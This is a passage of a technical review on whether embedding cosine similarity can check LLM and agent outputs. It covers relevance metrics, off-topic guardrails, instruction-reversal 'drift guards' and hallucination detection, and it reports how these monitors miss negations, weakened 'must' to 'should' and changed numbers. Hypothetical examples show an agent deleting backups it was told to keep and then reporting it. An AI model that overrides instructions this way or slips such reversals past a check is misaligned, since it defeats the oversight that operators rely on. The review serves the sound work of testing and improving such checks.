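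AR = (1/n) Σ cos(q, qᵢ)

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and what it cost, and the answer gives only the date. The generated questions will be only about the date. If their cosine similarities with the original question are 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78, answer relevance is their average, 0.81. A wrong date would get much the same score because it would lead to the same questions. Es and colleagues deliberately leave factual accuracy to other measures.

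RAGAS tested its answer relevance measure on WikiEval, a dataset built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. For each page, ChatGPT wrote a question, a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one. Two annotators chose the more relevant answer, agreeing in about 90% of cases and settling the rest by discussion. Answer relevance favoured the same answer as the annotators in 78% of cases. ChatGPT agreed with them in 52% of cases when it rated each answer from 0 to 10, and in 40% when it picked the better of the two.

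The test is harder than spotting off-topic text because both answers are about the right subject. But with 50 comparisons, the 78% has a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 87%. The ChatGPT baselines were also very weak, given that random guessing would score 50%. The result is little evidence of how the measure compares with a current LLM judge.

A more recent test is less encouraging. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, reimplemented the measure and compared it with two annotators on 90 answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy paper and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They converted its values to the annotators' three-point scale (not relevant, partly relevant, fully relevant). It agreed with the annotators on 90%, 80% and 82% of answers for the three documents, respectively. However, the annotators rated every answer on the first two documents fully relevant, so every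 disagreement there was a fully relevant answer that the measure marked down. Rating all answers "fully relevant" would have matched the annotators every time on those two documents. On *Alice*, the annotators marked down a few answers, but the measure marked down different ones.

### Objections to reading the cosine as an absolute value

*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues, 2024) tested Ragas on 715 questions about telecom standards. Some of the questions Ragas generated were trivial paraphrases or wrong. The paper's main objection is that answer relevance treats the cosine as a score on an absolute scale, when its size depends on the models used.

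In their results, mean answer relevance when the system had found the right passage was 0.78 with one encoder and 0.90 with another. Training the first encoder further on telecom text reduced the mean to 0.55, and then replacing the language model with a fine-tuned version reduced it to 0.36. In all of these set-ups, finding the wrong passage lowered the mean by at most 0.05. This is a slightly unfair test of the measure, since an answer based on the wrong passage may still address the question. Still, a value of 0.6 can't be interpreted without knowing which models produced it.

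The objection applies fully to a similarity check with a fixed threshold. It matters less for WikiEval, which compared two answers to the same question using the same models, and for the essay detectors, which ranked prompts against each other.

A classifier trained to judge relevance doesn't need cosine similarity. In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) had a language model write questions and answers from a collection of passages, then used them to train a small model to classify answers as relevant or not. The negative examples were answers to other questions and contradictory answers. On average across six datasets, the trained classifiers labeled 88% of answers correctly, 14.4 percentage points more than Ragas (74%). GPT-3.5, prompted with a few examples, classified 73% correctly, about the same as Ragas.

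Many of the irrelevant answers in this test came from the same Wikipedia page as the right one, so they were often on a related subject. In the simulated systems that the judges had to rank, 70–90% of answers were relevant. If the accuracy figures come from the same data, marking every answer relevant would be about 80% accurate, which is better than Ragas. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied a judge trained on text to code without retraining it, its rankings of systems agreed only weakly with the true order (a rank correlation of 0.28), so a judge for a coding agent would need training on code.

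Testing a measure on outputs from only one system can also make it look better than it is. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes a hypothetical measure based only on how easy each question is. It would correlate with human ratings because easy questions tend to get better answers, but it would give every system the same scores. A similarity check could be overrated for the same reason if simple tasks happen to have descriptions that any output resembles. Comparing several outputs for the same task avoids this problem.

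### Off-topic requests to chatbots

The clearest error rates for plain cosine similarity come from a different pairing, a user's request and the instructions that define a chatbot's purpose. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) wanted to stop chatbots from answering off-topic requests, such as a request for Python code sent to a health policy chatbot. They had GPT-4o generate instructions with on-topic and off-topic requests, and tested several detectors on 17,201 pairs.

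| Detector | AUROC | Off-topic requests caught | Flagged requests that were off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with a threshold | 0.89 | 42% | 97% |
| Nearest of six labelled examples | 0.90 | 63% | 94% |
| Untrained model reading both texts together | 0.73 | 93% | 53% |
| The same model, trained on the task | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| Small encoder with trained layers on top | 0.99 | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini as LLM judge | 0.99 | 99% | 95% |

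Without training for this task, the cosine ranks requests fairly well, but at the chosen threshold it misses 58% of the off-topic ones. It wrongly flags about 1% of on-topic requests, assuming half the pairs were off-topic.

The untrained model read both texts together and still did worse than cosine, so the improvement came from training. Training also worked for a detector that started from separate embeddings of the two texts, which fits the earlier finding that embeddings can contain information that cosine doesn't reveal. The trained detectors take about 0.03 seconds per pair on a modest graphics card, so speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer plain cosine.

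But GPT-4o generated both the training data and the main test data, which favours the trained detectors. When Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from other datasets with random instructions, the model that reads both texts together caught 74–83% of them. Plain cosine similarity may also do somewhat better on agents' outputs than on the opening requests tested here, because an agent's output tends to repeat words from its task.

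Wang also tried simpler methods on the synthetic prompts where carefully written anchor sentences had reached an AUROC of 0.92. Keyword matching reached 0.62, and an encoder that compared prompts with a generic list of words for bad habits reached 0.75. Random scores gave 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in this test mean little.

Most of these tests use text that is off-topic from the first word. Conversations often drift off topic gradually, and *PersonaDrift* (2025), a benchmark of simulated conversations for monitoring dementia, describes gradual drift as harder to detect. Its simpler detectors combine similarity to the prompt with keyword overlap and two other similarity measures instead of relying on a single cosine similarity.

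### Where the method stands in 2026

Plain cosine checks are still used. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of such checks in agent software, examined 11 likely examples and found that nine compared a cosine with a fixed threshold. The thresholds ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, partly because the checks do different jobs, such as removing duplicate documents or deciding whether to reuse a stored answer. One evaluator in LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit, uses a default threshold of 0.8 to judge whether an answer is correct.

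*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a question-answering system that uses cosine similarity to keep its model on topic. The system rejects a question if its average cosine with the retrieved passages is below 0.3, and an answer if its average is below 0.5. The paper says these thresholds exclude most unwanted behaviour but gives no error rates. The second check doesn't compare the answer with the question, so an answer about brakes could pass when the engineer asked about signals, if the search found passages about brakes.

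The score is a usable first filter for blatantly off-topic text, but a trained classifier or an LLM judge is more accurate, if the budget allows for one. Comparing scores also seems safer than setting a fixed threshold. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) uses such a comparison to choose an encoder for judging how speech models continue a prompt. Each prompt has a right and a wrong continuation, and a suitable encoder should give the right one the higher cosine similarity at least as often as people choose it.

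Someone running an agent could adapt the essay method by comparing each output with its own task and with, say, 30 other recent tasks. If many of the other tasks have a higher cosine similarity to the output than its own task does, the output is worth checking. This needs no fixed cosine threshold, but it would work poorly for an agent whose tasks are nearly all alike, such as one that only processes refunds.

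## Why can an instruction and its reversal score almost the same?

Suppose someone tells an agent "Do not delete the old backups" and the agent's plan begins "Delete the old backups". The plan is on topic, so a filter for off-topic text should pass it. It also reuses four of the instruction's six words, and cosine similarity tends to rise with shared words. A plan that follows the instruction but uses different words, such as "Keep all earlier copies of the data", shares only "the" with it. The token Jaccard similarity to the instruction is 0.67 for the reversal and 0.08 for the paraphrase.

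Other changes of meaning take equally small edits. Weakening "must" to "should" replaces one word, and raising a refund limit from $50 to $500 adds one digit. A paraphrase has to replace words, so an encoder that tracked only wording would score most reversals above most paraphrases. Real encoders respond to meaning as well, but often too weakly to make up for the difference in wording.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. The original 44-word sentence announced that more funding "may be available" for grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The reversal scored higher, perhaps because it added one word instead of two. One example is weak evidence, but larger studies have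 found similar results.

### Measurements from 2019 to 2025

*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compared six types of encoder current at the time. The best agreed well with experts' ratings of ordinary sentence pairs, with a correlation of 0.82. The researchers then created contradictory pairs by negating some sentences and replacing words in others with antonyms. All six encoders gave these pairs a higher average cosine than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. One encoder, Sent2vec, averaged 0.97 for negations, 0.98 for antonyms and 0.71 for the similar pairs. The three groups contained only 13, 7 and 11 pairs, so the researchers did not test for statistical significance. They explain the antonym result by saying that these encoders learn similar vectors for words that occur in similar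 contexts, as "increase" and "decrease" do.

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, tested all-mpnet-base-v2 on translations containing deliberate errors. Their sensitivity figure reflects how far an error lowers the score, with 0 meaning no change. It was 0.98 when an unrelated sentence replaced the translation, 0.14 for a negation and 0.01 for a changed number.

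Encoders released since then do somewhat better. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight general-purpose encoders on a standard dataset of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. It used each encoder to compare the first sentence of each pair with the second sentence and with the first sentence's negation. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, the negation scored higher than the second sentence in 52% of cases. For pairs rated above 0.8, it scored higher in 23%.

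The encoders usually scored close paraphrases above negations, but those paraphrases often kept much of the original wording, which made the test easier. For example, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" was paired with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", a token Jaccard similarity of 0.50. Even with this overlap, bge-base-en-v1.5 scored the negation higher (0.96) than the paraphrase (0.88).

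Requests to an agent may be harder to tell apart from their reversals. Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, edited 1,563 short programming requests from Stack Overflow. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the mean cosine between a request and its edited version was 0.83 after synonym swaps, 0.88 after adding or removing a negation and 0.77 after antonym swaps. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the means were 0.79, 0.78 and 0.72. Two unrelated requests scored below 0.1 with either encoder. GPT-4o (2024), used as an LLM judge, distinguished synonym swaps from reversals much better, giving 0.72 for synonyms, 0.29 for negations and 0.25 for antonyms. Software made the edits, and automatic synonym swaps can also distort a request, so the low synonym scores may be only partly due to the encoders.

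Nikiema and colleagues found the same problem in code. They changed an operator in working programs, such as a plus to a minus, and confirmed that the altered programs no longer passed their tests. With text-embedding-3-large, the altered programs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.87 to the originals. Programs that still worked, but had new variable names, different formatting or unused lines, scored 0.82.

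Encoders are particularly weak at distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 questions with two candidate answers each. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other gave the same investor 5%. On average, the correct answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question in 54% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Encoders built from text-generating models reached 56%, and the older type reached 51%.

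Accuracy also depended on the number's format. Qwen3-Embedding-8B chose correctly 54% of the time for whole numbers up to 999 and 70% for single-digit percentages. With four-digit numbers, the average across all encoders was exactly 50%. This test pairs a question with an answer, so it resembles comparing a task with an output more than the tests with edited sentences do. It is also harder than detecting a changed digit, because the embeddings have to reflect that 20 is over 15 and 5 is not. An encoder might do better if a correct output only had to repeat a number from the task.

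### Separating wording from meaning

In every test that used edited copies, the reversal stayed close to the original wording. A high score could mean that the encoder can't detect the change in meaning, or that it detects the change but gives more weight to the shared words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, the August 2026 audit by Scott Frias, distinguishes between the two explanations.

Frias paired each of 20 instructions and statements with four variants, making 80 pairs. Two variants kept the original decision and two reversed it. One variant of each kind stayed close to the original wording and the other moved far from it, so overlap was balanced between the two kinds. Frias built the pairs without running any encoder, so no encoder's scores could influence the choice of examples.

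The backup instruction illustrates the design. The last column shows scores for an imaginary encoder whose cosine is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the overlap, with another 0.05 added if the decision is the same. The overlaps are rounded to 0.7 and 0.1.

| Compared with "Do not delete the old backups" | Decision | Token Jaccard | Imaginary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not delete any old backups" | Same | 0.71 | 0.83 |
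| "Delete the old backups" | Opposite | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| "Keep all earlier copies of the data" | Same | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| "Wipe all earlier copies of the data" | Opposite | 0.08 | 0.54 |

This encoder does detect the reversal. When overlap is equal, the sentence with the right decision always scores 0.05 higher, so the AUROC for the decision is 1. But a test that uses only the two most natural examples gives the opposite result. A reversal that changes a word or two scores 0.78 and a paraphrase in new words scores 0.59, so the reversal scores higher every time and the AUROC is 0.

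Frias found this effect in real encoders by testing nine configurations of seven encoders on two tasks. One was to tell whether two hypotheses differ, and the other was to tell whether a constraint survives a rewrite. When Frias compared only close reversals with distant paraphrases, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. With overlap held constant, the AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with medians of 0.74 and 0.73 on the two tasks.

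The best results came from the hardest comparison in the balanced set, between a complete reversal and a paraphrase that each shared about 72% of their words with the original. The two strongest encoders, from the bge and mxbai families, reached 0.90 on the hypothesis task and 0.79 and 0.82 on the constraint task. So these encoders represent the difference between doing something and not doing it, and a naively built test set makes them look worse at detecting it than they are. Frias suggests that such test sets may be why many people believe embeddings can't represent negation at all. Blagec and colleagues' high cosines fit this explanation, because their contradictory pairs also differed only by small edits.

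Wording still had a much stronger effect. When Frias held the decision constant and compared close with distant wording, the AUROC was between 0.975 and 1.000 for all nine configurations. This is partly due to the design, since the close and distant variants differed in Jaccard overlap by about two thirds. For pairs whose overlap differed by only 0.08 to 0.16, the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

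Even an encoder that detects reversals can therefore fail in a similarity check. In the imaginary example, a threshold of 0.80 separates the two sentences with close wording, and 0.56 separates the two with distant wording. No single threshold does both, because any threshold low enough to pass the faithful paraphrase at 0.59 also passes the reversal at 0.78. In the audit, the best thresholds for close and distant wording differed by a median of 0.26.

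How much this matters depends on how heavily people and agents reword instructions. If an agent usually copies an instruction with light edits, its faithful versions and its reversals will overlap with the original to a similar degree, and a strong encoder may separate them fairly well. If it usually restates instructions in its own words, the naive comparison is representative of the cases the check will be used on.

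The samples are small, with ten pairs per task for each combination of decision and overlap, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 result runs from 0.73 to 1.00. One language model generated the pairs, all short software or clinical instructions, and one person labelled them. The broad contrast between wording and decision is large enough to hold despite these limits, but the ranking of individual encoders may not hold.

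### The deployed drift guard

Frias also tested a "drift guard" from a working system. It compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags the rewrite if their cosine similarity is below 0.60 (1 − cosine exceeds 0.4). The guard uses the encoder nomic-embed-text-v1.5, with embeddings cut to 256 dimensions.

In this test, the guard passed all 56 changes that broke an instruction's meaning, along with all 15 faithful rewrites. One of the 56 turned an order to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an order to administer it, and the cosine similarity was 0.9608. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.832, far above the threshold.

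Raising the threshold would not have helped, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the broken ones. Even when Frias chose the best threshold using the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad rewrites flagged and the share of good rewrites passed, so 0.5 is chance.

Frias used two sets of changes. One was in-sample, and a separate session wrote the other without access to the existing examples or code. The AUROC for four kinds of change was as follows.

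| Change | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every weakened instruction scored higher than every faithful rewrite. That set had only 5 faithful rewrites and the second had 10, so the exact values are unreliable, but the same two changes ranked lowest in both sets. Negation, which gets most of the research attention, was close to chance. Weakened instructions may score high because "must" and "should" are close in meaning as well as in spelling and position, so swapping them moves the embedding very little. Yet for an agent handling payments, "you should verify the customer's identity" leaves room to skip a check that "you must" requires.

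The thresholds that come with popular software did no better. Here are the ones Frias examined besides the drift guard's.

| Component | Cosine threshold | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Two agent memory systems | 0.30 and 0.40 | Varies with the system |
| LlamaIndex answer evaluator | 0.80 | Whether an answer is correct |
| Cache of earlier answers | 0.80 | Whether to reuse a stored answer |
| A vendor's rule for drift | 0.85 | Whether a text has drifted meaningfully |
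| LangChain redundancy filter | 0.95 | Whether to drop a document as a duplicate |

Frias tested the five distinct values with every configuration on both tasks, for 90 combinations. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, with a median of 0.525. In tests of the components, the LlamaIndex evaluator accepted 43–85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. In 20–90% of cases, the filter from LangChain, another toolkit for building agents, discarded a document that disagreed with the one it kept. A user could therefore lose the only document that contradicts an outdated policy.

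None of the four test suites that Frias inspected contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite decisions. Developers could see every supplied test pass and never learn about the problem. These results come from Frias's own examples, not from records of the components in use, so they don't show how often the errors happen in practice.

### Repairs that do not carry over to new text

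Frias tried three obvious remedies on the drift guard's two sets of instructions: using a better encoder, correcting the score for word overlap, and replacing the cosine with a model that reads both texts together.

Replacing the encoder with the strong mxbai model gave 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the separately written one, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. The encoder could tell reversals from paraphrases when their overlap was equal, but in these sets the overlap usually differed.

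For the second repair, Frias fitted a logistic regression on the cosine and the token Jaccard, which lets the cosine needed to pass rise with the word overlap. The regression reached 0.750 on the first set and 0.533 on the second. Frias had predicted that this method would pass on new text.

The correction probably failed because the link between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. Faithful rewrites had a Jaccard overlap between 0.11 and 0.50 in the first set and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the second. A rule trained to penalize high overlap will reject faithful rewrites from an author who changes few words. A team that tested the correction only on its own examples would have seen 0.750 and might have deployed it.

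The third repair was an entailment model, which takes two texts together and predicts whether one follows from the other. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second. The confidence interval for the second figure is 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could still be of some use, but the test is no reason to rely on it.

Changing the formula for distance doesn't help much either. Nikiema and colleagues report that Euclidean distance improves results by 24–66% over cosine for CodeBERT, an encoder for program code. But by their own figures, programs with a changed operator still scored 0.76 under the new measure, while programs that worked exactly as before scored 0.69. All the scores had fallen, and the order was still wrong. For embeddings of length 1, the two measures can't rank pairs differently at all, because

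‖a − b‖ = √(2(1 − cos(a, b)))

and the distance falls whenever the cosine rises. Frias proves a similar result for a system that projected its finished embeddings into a curved, hyperbolic space. The projection changed the numbers but left the ranking as it was.

Cao changes the cosine in a more useful way, by giving some entries of the embedding more weight than others. The method needs examples that each consist of a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation. For every entry k, it calculates how much that entry adds to the cosine with the paraphrase, subtracts how much it adds to the cosine with the negation, and averages the difference over all examples. With the averages rescaled so that the largest is 1, and called vₖ, the weight of the entry is

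wₖ = exp(a vₖ) / Σ exp(a vᵢ)

The constant a controls how strongly the weights favour entries that respond to negation. At a = 0, all weights are equal and the result is the ordinary cosine. Cao tested the weighting on SemAntoNeg, a benchmark in which an encoder must pick the right paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with antonyms. Weights learned from 200 of its examples raised the average accuracy of eight encoders from 59% to 74%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

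This supports the earlier finding that embeddings can contain information that cosine similarity doesn't reflect. But weights that Cao learned from simple negations in another dataset raised accuracy on SemAntoNeg by only 2.4 points. As with Frias's correction for overlap, much of the gain depended on having examples like those in the test.

### Encoders trained on negation and hedging

A more thorough remedy is to train the encoder itself on reversals. Anschütz and colleagues did this with all-mpnet-base-v2, using sentence pairs that either paraphrased or contradicted each other. In the resulting encoder, NegMPNet, sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65 and sensitivity to antonyms rose from 0.07 to 0.24. The training barely helped with changed numbers, where sensitivity went from 0.01 to 0.02. Sensitivity to a replaced name fell from 0.12 to 0.04, which would be a bad tradeoff for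 an agent that must work on the right customer's account.

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used more varied examples in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. For each of 31,000 sentences, they had GPT-3.5 write four versions negated in different ways, such as with "no", a prefix like "non-" or an opposite verb, and two versions hedged with words such as "probably". Contrastive training then pulled the hedged versions towards the original and pushed the negated ones away.

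The trained encoder is called HedgeMPNet. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After training, the cosines were 0.39 and 0.85. On NevIR, a search benchmark with pairs of queries that differ by a negation, the encoder ranked the documents correctly for 8% of pairs before training and 41% after. Chance is 25%, so the original encoder's errors were systematic, and the trained encoder did better than guessing but still got most pairs wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger language model that read the query and both documents together, got 74% without special training.

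HedgeMPNet could make a check worse at catching weakened obligations, such as a "must" that becomes "should". It is trained to treat a hedged sentence as a good match for the original, and the list of hedging words that Truong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 includes both "must" and "should". Their benchmarks concentrate on negation, so they don't show how the encoder handles this change. A developer who needs to detect it would have to train the encoder on such pairs, with the weakened version as a negative.

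Both encoders also became worse at ordinary search. On a standard collection of retrieval tests, the original encoder scored 43.1, NegMPNet 36.1 and HedgeMPNet 35.8. On one of them, which matches scientific claims with evidence, the original encoder scored 65.6 and NegMPNet 30.8. Truong and colleagues found that training on negations alone hurt retrieval most, and adding the hedged sentences reduced the loss.

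The trade-off is smaller in some newer work. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026), an encoder trained on terms and their definitions, with hard negatives, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a negation test. It became slightly worse at finding paraphrases of noun phrases, with the right one among its top ten results 66% of the time, down from 70% before training.

These losses resemble the topical collapse that Sparacino and colleagues saw when they trained an encoder to recognise which side an argument takes. A similarity check depends on recognising the subject, and a negation-aware encoder could do that less well than the original. It may be better to keep the original score for relevance and add a second score to detect reversals. Cao similarly recommends applying the new weights only in tasks where negation matters.

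### From pairs of instructions to an agent's output

Most of this evidence compares an instruction or a sentence with an edited copy of itself. Agents produce such pairs when they pass a task to another agent, summarise a long conversation, or restate the request before starting work. The results apply almost directly to a similarity check on any of these steps, which would probably miss a dropped "not".

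A finished output usually differs more from its task than an instruction differs from its reversal. Suppose an agent told not to delete the backups reports "I deleted the old backups". Its report has a Jaccard similarity of 0.38 with the task, while a compliant report such as "All earlier copies are still in place" shares no words with it. The report of the violation would probably also have the higher embedding similarity, although nobody has measured this pair. In a longer report, the sentence about the deletion would have less effect on the score.

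Frias recommends testing any such check on matched pairs of examples before using it. Some pairs should share their wording but differ in the decision, and others should share the decision but almost no words. Someone other than the check's developers should write part of the set, because the overlap correction looked sound until Frias tried it on text from a separate session.

Simple rules can catch some of the changes that cosine similarity misses. Medical software has used a program called NegEx since 2001 to find negated findings in patients' records, and Blagec and colleagues suggest that a simple negation detector could help with similarity too. For an agent, a few lines of code could list the numbers, negations and words like "must" in the original instruction and check whether they appear in the rewritten one. This would catch "$50" becoming "$500" and "must" becoming "should", both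 of which the encoders handled badly. It would also flag harmless rewrites, including "Keep all earlier copies of the data", which has no "not". An LLM judge could then read only the flagged cases.

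## Can the score separate correct answers from wrong ones?

A wrong answer to a question normally names the same things as the right one. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a large set of right and wrong answers, includes the question of which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also called the Midland Trail. The right answer is Highway 60, and the wrong one is Highway 70.

Suppose one agent replies "U.S. Highway 60 gives access to Zilpo Road and is also called the Midland Trail", and another sends the same sentence with 70 in place of 60. Both replies have a token Jaccard of 0.88 with the question. A third agent correctly replies "Drivers reach it from Route 60", which shares no words with the question. Lexical overlap cannot distinguish 60 from 70, and the cosine can be higher for 60 only if the encoder has learned to associate that number with that road.

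Encoders learn some facts in training, but not reliably. In *RAR-b*, Xiao, Hudson and Al Moubayed (2024) tested whether a question's embedding is closer to the right answer than to the other choices, using problems about everyday situations, time, space and other subjects. They concluded that encoders without special training for reasoning may still be far from competent at this, although encoders built from text-generating models were narrowing the gap. Deng and colleagues found that encoders also generally struggle with numerical details.

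### Comparing the answer with the question

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) measured the cosine similarity between questions and their answers, which is close to comparing an agent's task with its output. One test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that each come with a true answer and a false one based on a common misconception. The AUROC was 0.365, so the false answers tended to score higher than the true ones. Style may explain part of this inversion, because the true answers in this set are longer and more hedged than the false ones.

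Marín therefore built another set of 212 questions on programming, finance, medicine and other subjects, with right and wrong answers of similar length. A non-expert wrote the wrong answers from memory. Across four encoders, the right answer had the higher cosine similarity in 69–78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When a language model wrote the wrong answers, the figure was 73–76%.

The cosine contains some information about correctness, probably because people who don't know an answer borrow words from neighbouring subjects. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the non-expert described the correction of misfolded proteins, using terms such as "refolding". The right answer scored higher in 88% of pairs on subjects like this, but in only 57% on technical subjects, where right and wrong answers follow the same template.

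The average difference in cosine between correct and wrong answers was only 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the encoder. This difference would be hard to use in a similarity check, which scores one answer at a time without the correct one for comparison. Cosine probably varies by more than that between questions, so a fixed threshold would often misclassify answers.

### Comparing the answer with source documents

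*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) compared answers from retrieval-augmented generation with the retrieved documents, not with the question, and counted an answer as wrong if the documents didn't support it. Wrong answers should be easier to detect this way than by comparing an output with its task, because the documents, unlike most task descriptions, usually contain the right answer.

Most of the results come from a suspicion score, which is the average of three scores that are each higher when an answer looks less well supported. The first is 1 − the cosine similarity between the answer and the closest document. The second comes from an entailment model, which estimates how likely the documents are to support the answer's weakest sentence. The third is the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents.

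Sinha chose the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses known examples to control an error rate. It starts with n wrong answers, sorted from the lowest suspicion score to the highest. If α is the share of wrong answers that the check may miss, the threshold τ is the score in position k:

τ = s₍ₖ₎, where k = ⌈(n + 1)α⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 99 wrong answers and α = 0.05, k is 5, so τ is the fifth-lowest score. If a new wrong answer of the same kind is ranked with these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Five of those places are below τ, so the check misses 5% of new wrong answers and catches 95%. Rounding up can push the miss rate slightly over the target, to 5.03% with 595 examples, but the difference is too small to matter here.

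The guarantee no longer holds if new errors differ in kind from those used to set the threshold. It also doesn't limit false alarms, which Sinha measured separately, because the calculation uses no correct answers.

| Dataset | Where the wrong answers came from | Errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers to other questions | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |
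| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 97% | 50% |

Answers swapped in from other questions were easy to detect, much like off-topic text. They averaged a suspicion score of 0.49, against 0.11 for right answers. On HaluEval, wrong answers averaged 0.33 and right answers 0.30. Catching 95% of the errors on HaluEval required lowering the threshold to 0.06, which also flagged every right answer.

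Sinha tested the cosine by itself only on HaluEval, along with several other detectors.

| Detector | Errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, bge-base-en-v1.5 | 94% | 100% |
| Cosine, text-embedding-3-large | 95% | 100% |
| Relevance model that reads both texts together | 95% | 99% |
| Combination of entailment models | 93% | 57% |
| LLM judge | 67% | 7% |

The paper often calls the judge GPT-4, but it was GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The judge's 7% false alarm rate is not directly comparable with the others because it missed a third of the errors. Sinha estimates that the suspicion score, with a threshold that also caught 67% of errors, would still have flagged about 78% of right answers, so the judge is clearly better even when both catch the same share of errors. Sinha puts the judge's cost at about $0.10 per 1,000 answers. The paper's summary counts the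 entailment models among the methods that fail, but they flagged far more wrong answers than right ones.

### Problems with the HaluEval result

A check that flags 67% of wrong answers and 78% of right ones is worse than flagging answers at random. If the embeddings couldn't detect the errors, the two rates should be about equal, so some other difference between the answers was probably affecting the score.

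Answer length is a likely explanation. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that HaluEval's right answers average 14 characters and its wrong ones 66. A right answer of one or two words shares little with a whole paragraph, while a longer wrong answer can repeat several of the paragraph's terms. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) excludes HaluEval because always choosing the shorter answer is right 95.9% of the time.

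HaluEval's wrong answers are also not natural mistakes, although Sinha calls them real hallucinations. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write plausible false answers and then select the most convincing ones. Marín got the opposite result on the same dataset, with the right answer closer to the question in 88–97% of pairs. But with all-mpnet-base-v2, the right and wrong answers had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10 with each other, about what that encoder gives unrelated texts. That seems too low for pairs like Highway 60 and Highway 70, so Marín's HaluEval figures may also be unreliable.

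RAGTruth is better evidence, because its errors arose while models were answering questions, summarising documents and describing data. The suspicion score caught 95% of them but also flagged 88% of faithful answers, which is only slightly better than chance. The 88% comes from 65 faithful answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 94.5%. The WikiBio figure is even less certain, because about 92% of its 238 biographies contain errors, leaving only about 19 accurate ones.

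### Do better models make errors harder to detect?

Sinha argues that GPT-3, the older model, invented facts that moved its biographies away from the source, while ChatGPT's errors in HaluEval stayed close to the source. As evidence, the paper says that the pattern on HaluEval reverses on WikiBio, where texts with errors score higher than accurate ones. But in the paper's own results, texts with errors have the higher mean score on both datasets, at 0.162 versus 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 versus 0.302 on HaluEval.

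The gap is wider on WikiBio, but the two datasets differ in more than the model. WikiBio has long biographies with spontaneous errors, while the other dataset has short answers that ChatGPT made wrong on purpose. RAGTruth allows a fairer comparison because several models did the same kinds of tasks. The false alarm rate there was 89% for OpenAI's models, 88% for Mistral's and 86% for Llama 2, but each family had too few faithful answers for those differences to be meaningful.

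The claim may still be true, because a weak model is more likely to go completely off topic. Testing it would require older and newer models to answer the same questions and people to label the mistakes.

### Comparing the answer with a reference answer

The cosine is more useful for judging correctness when the output is compared with a known correct answer. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, compared models' answers with reference answers using the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The mean cosine was 0.70 for answers that an LLM judge marked correct and 0.28 for those it marked incorrect. A wrong medical answer may name a different disease or drug, which changes its subject as well as its accuracy. When the models had to reconstruct a whole exam question, the gap was smaller, at 0.57 against 0.43.

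Embedding similarity still has trouble with near misses. *RFCLLM* (2026), which tests models on how network protocols work, compared an LLM judge with a cosine threshold of 0.6. The threshold accepted "Disconnected" when the right answer was "Connected", and it rejected a correct answer that described a token request in more words than the reference did. No single threshold could correct both mistakes, because the wrong answer scored higher than the correct one.

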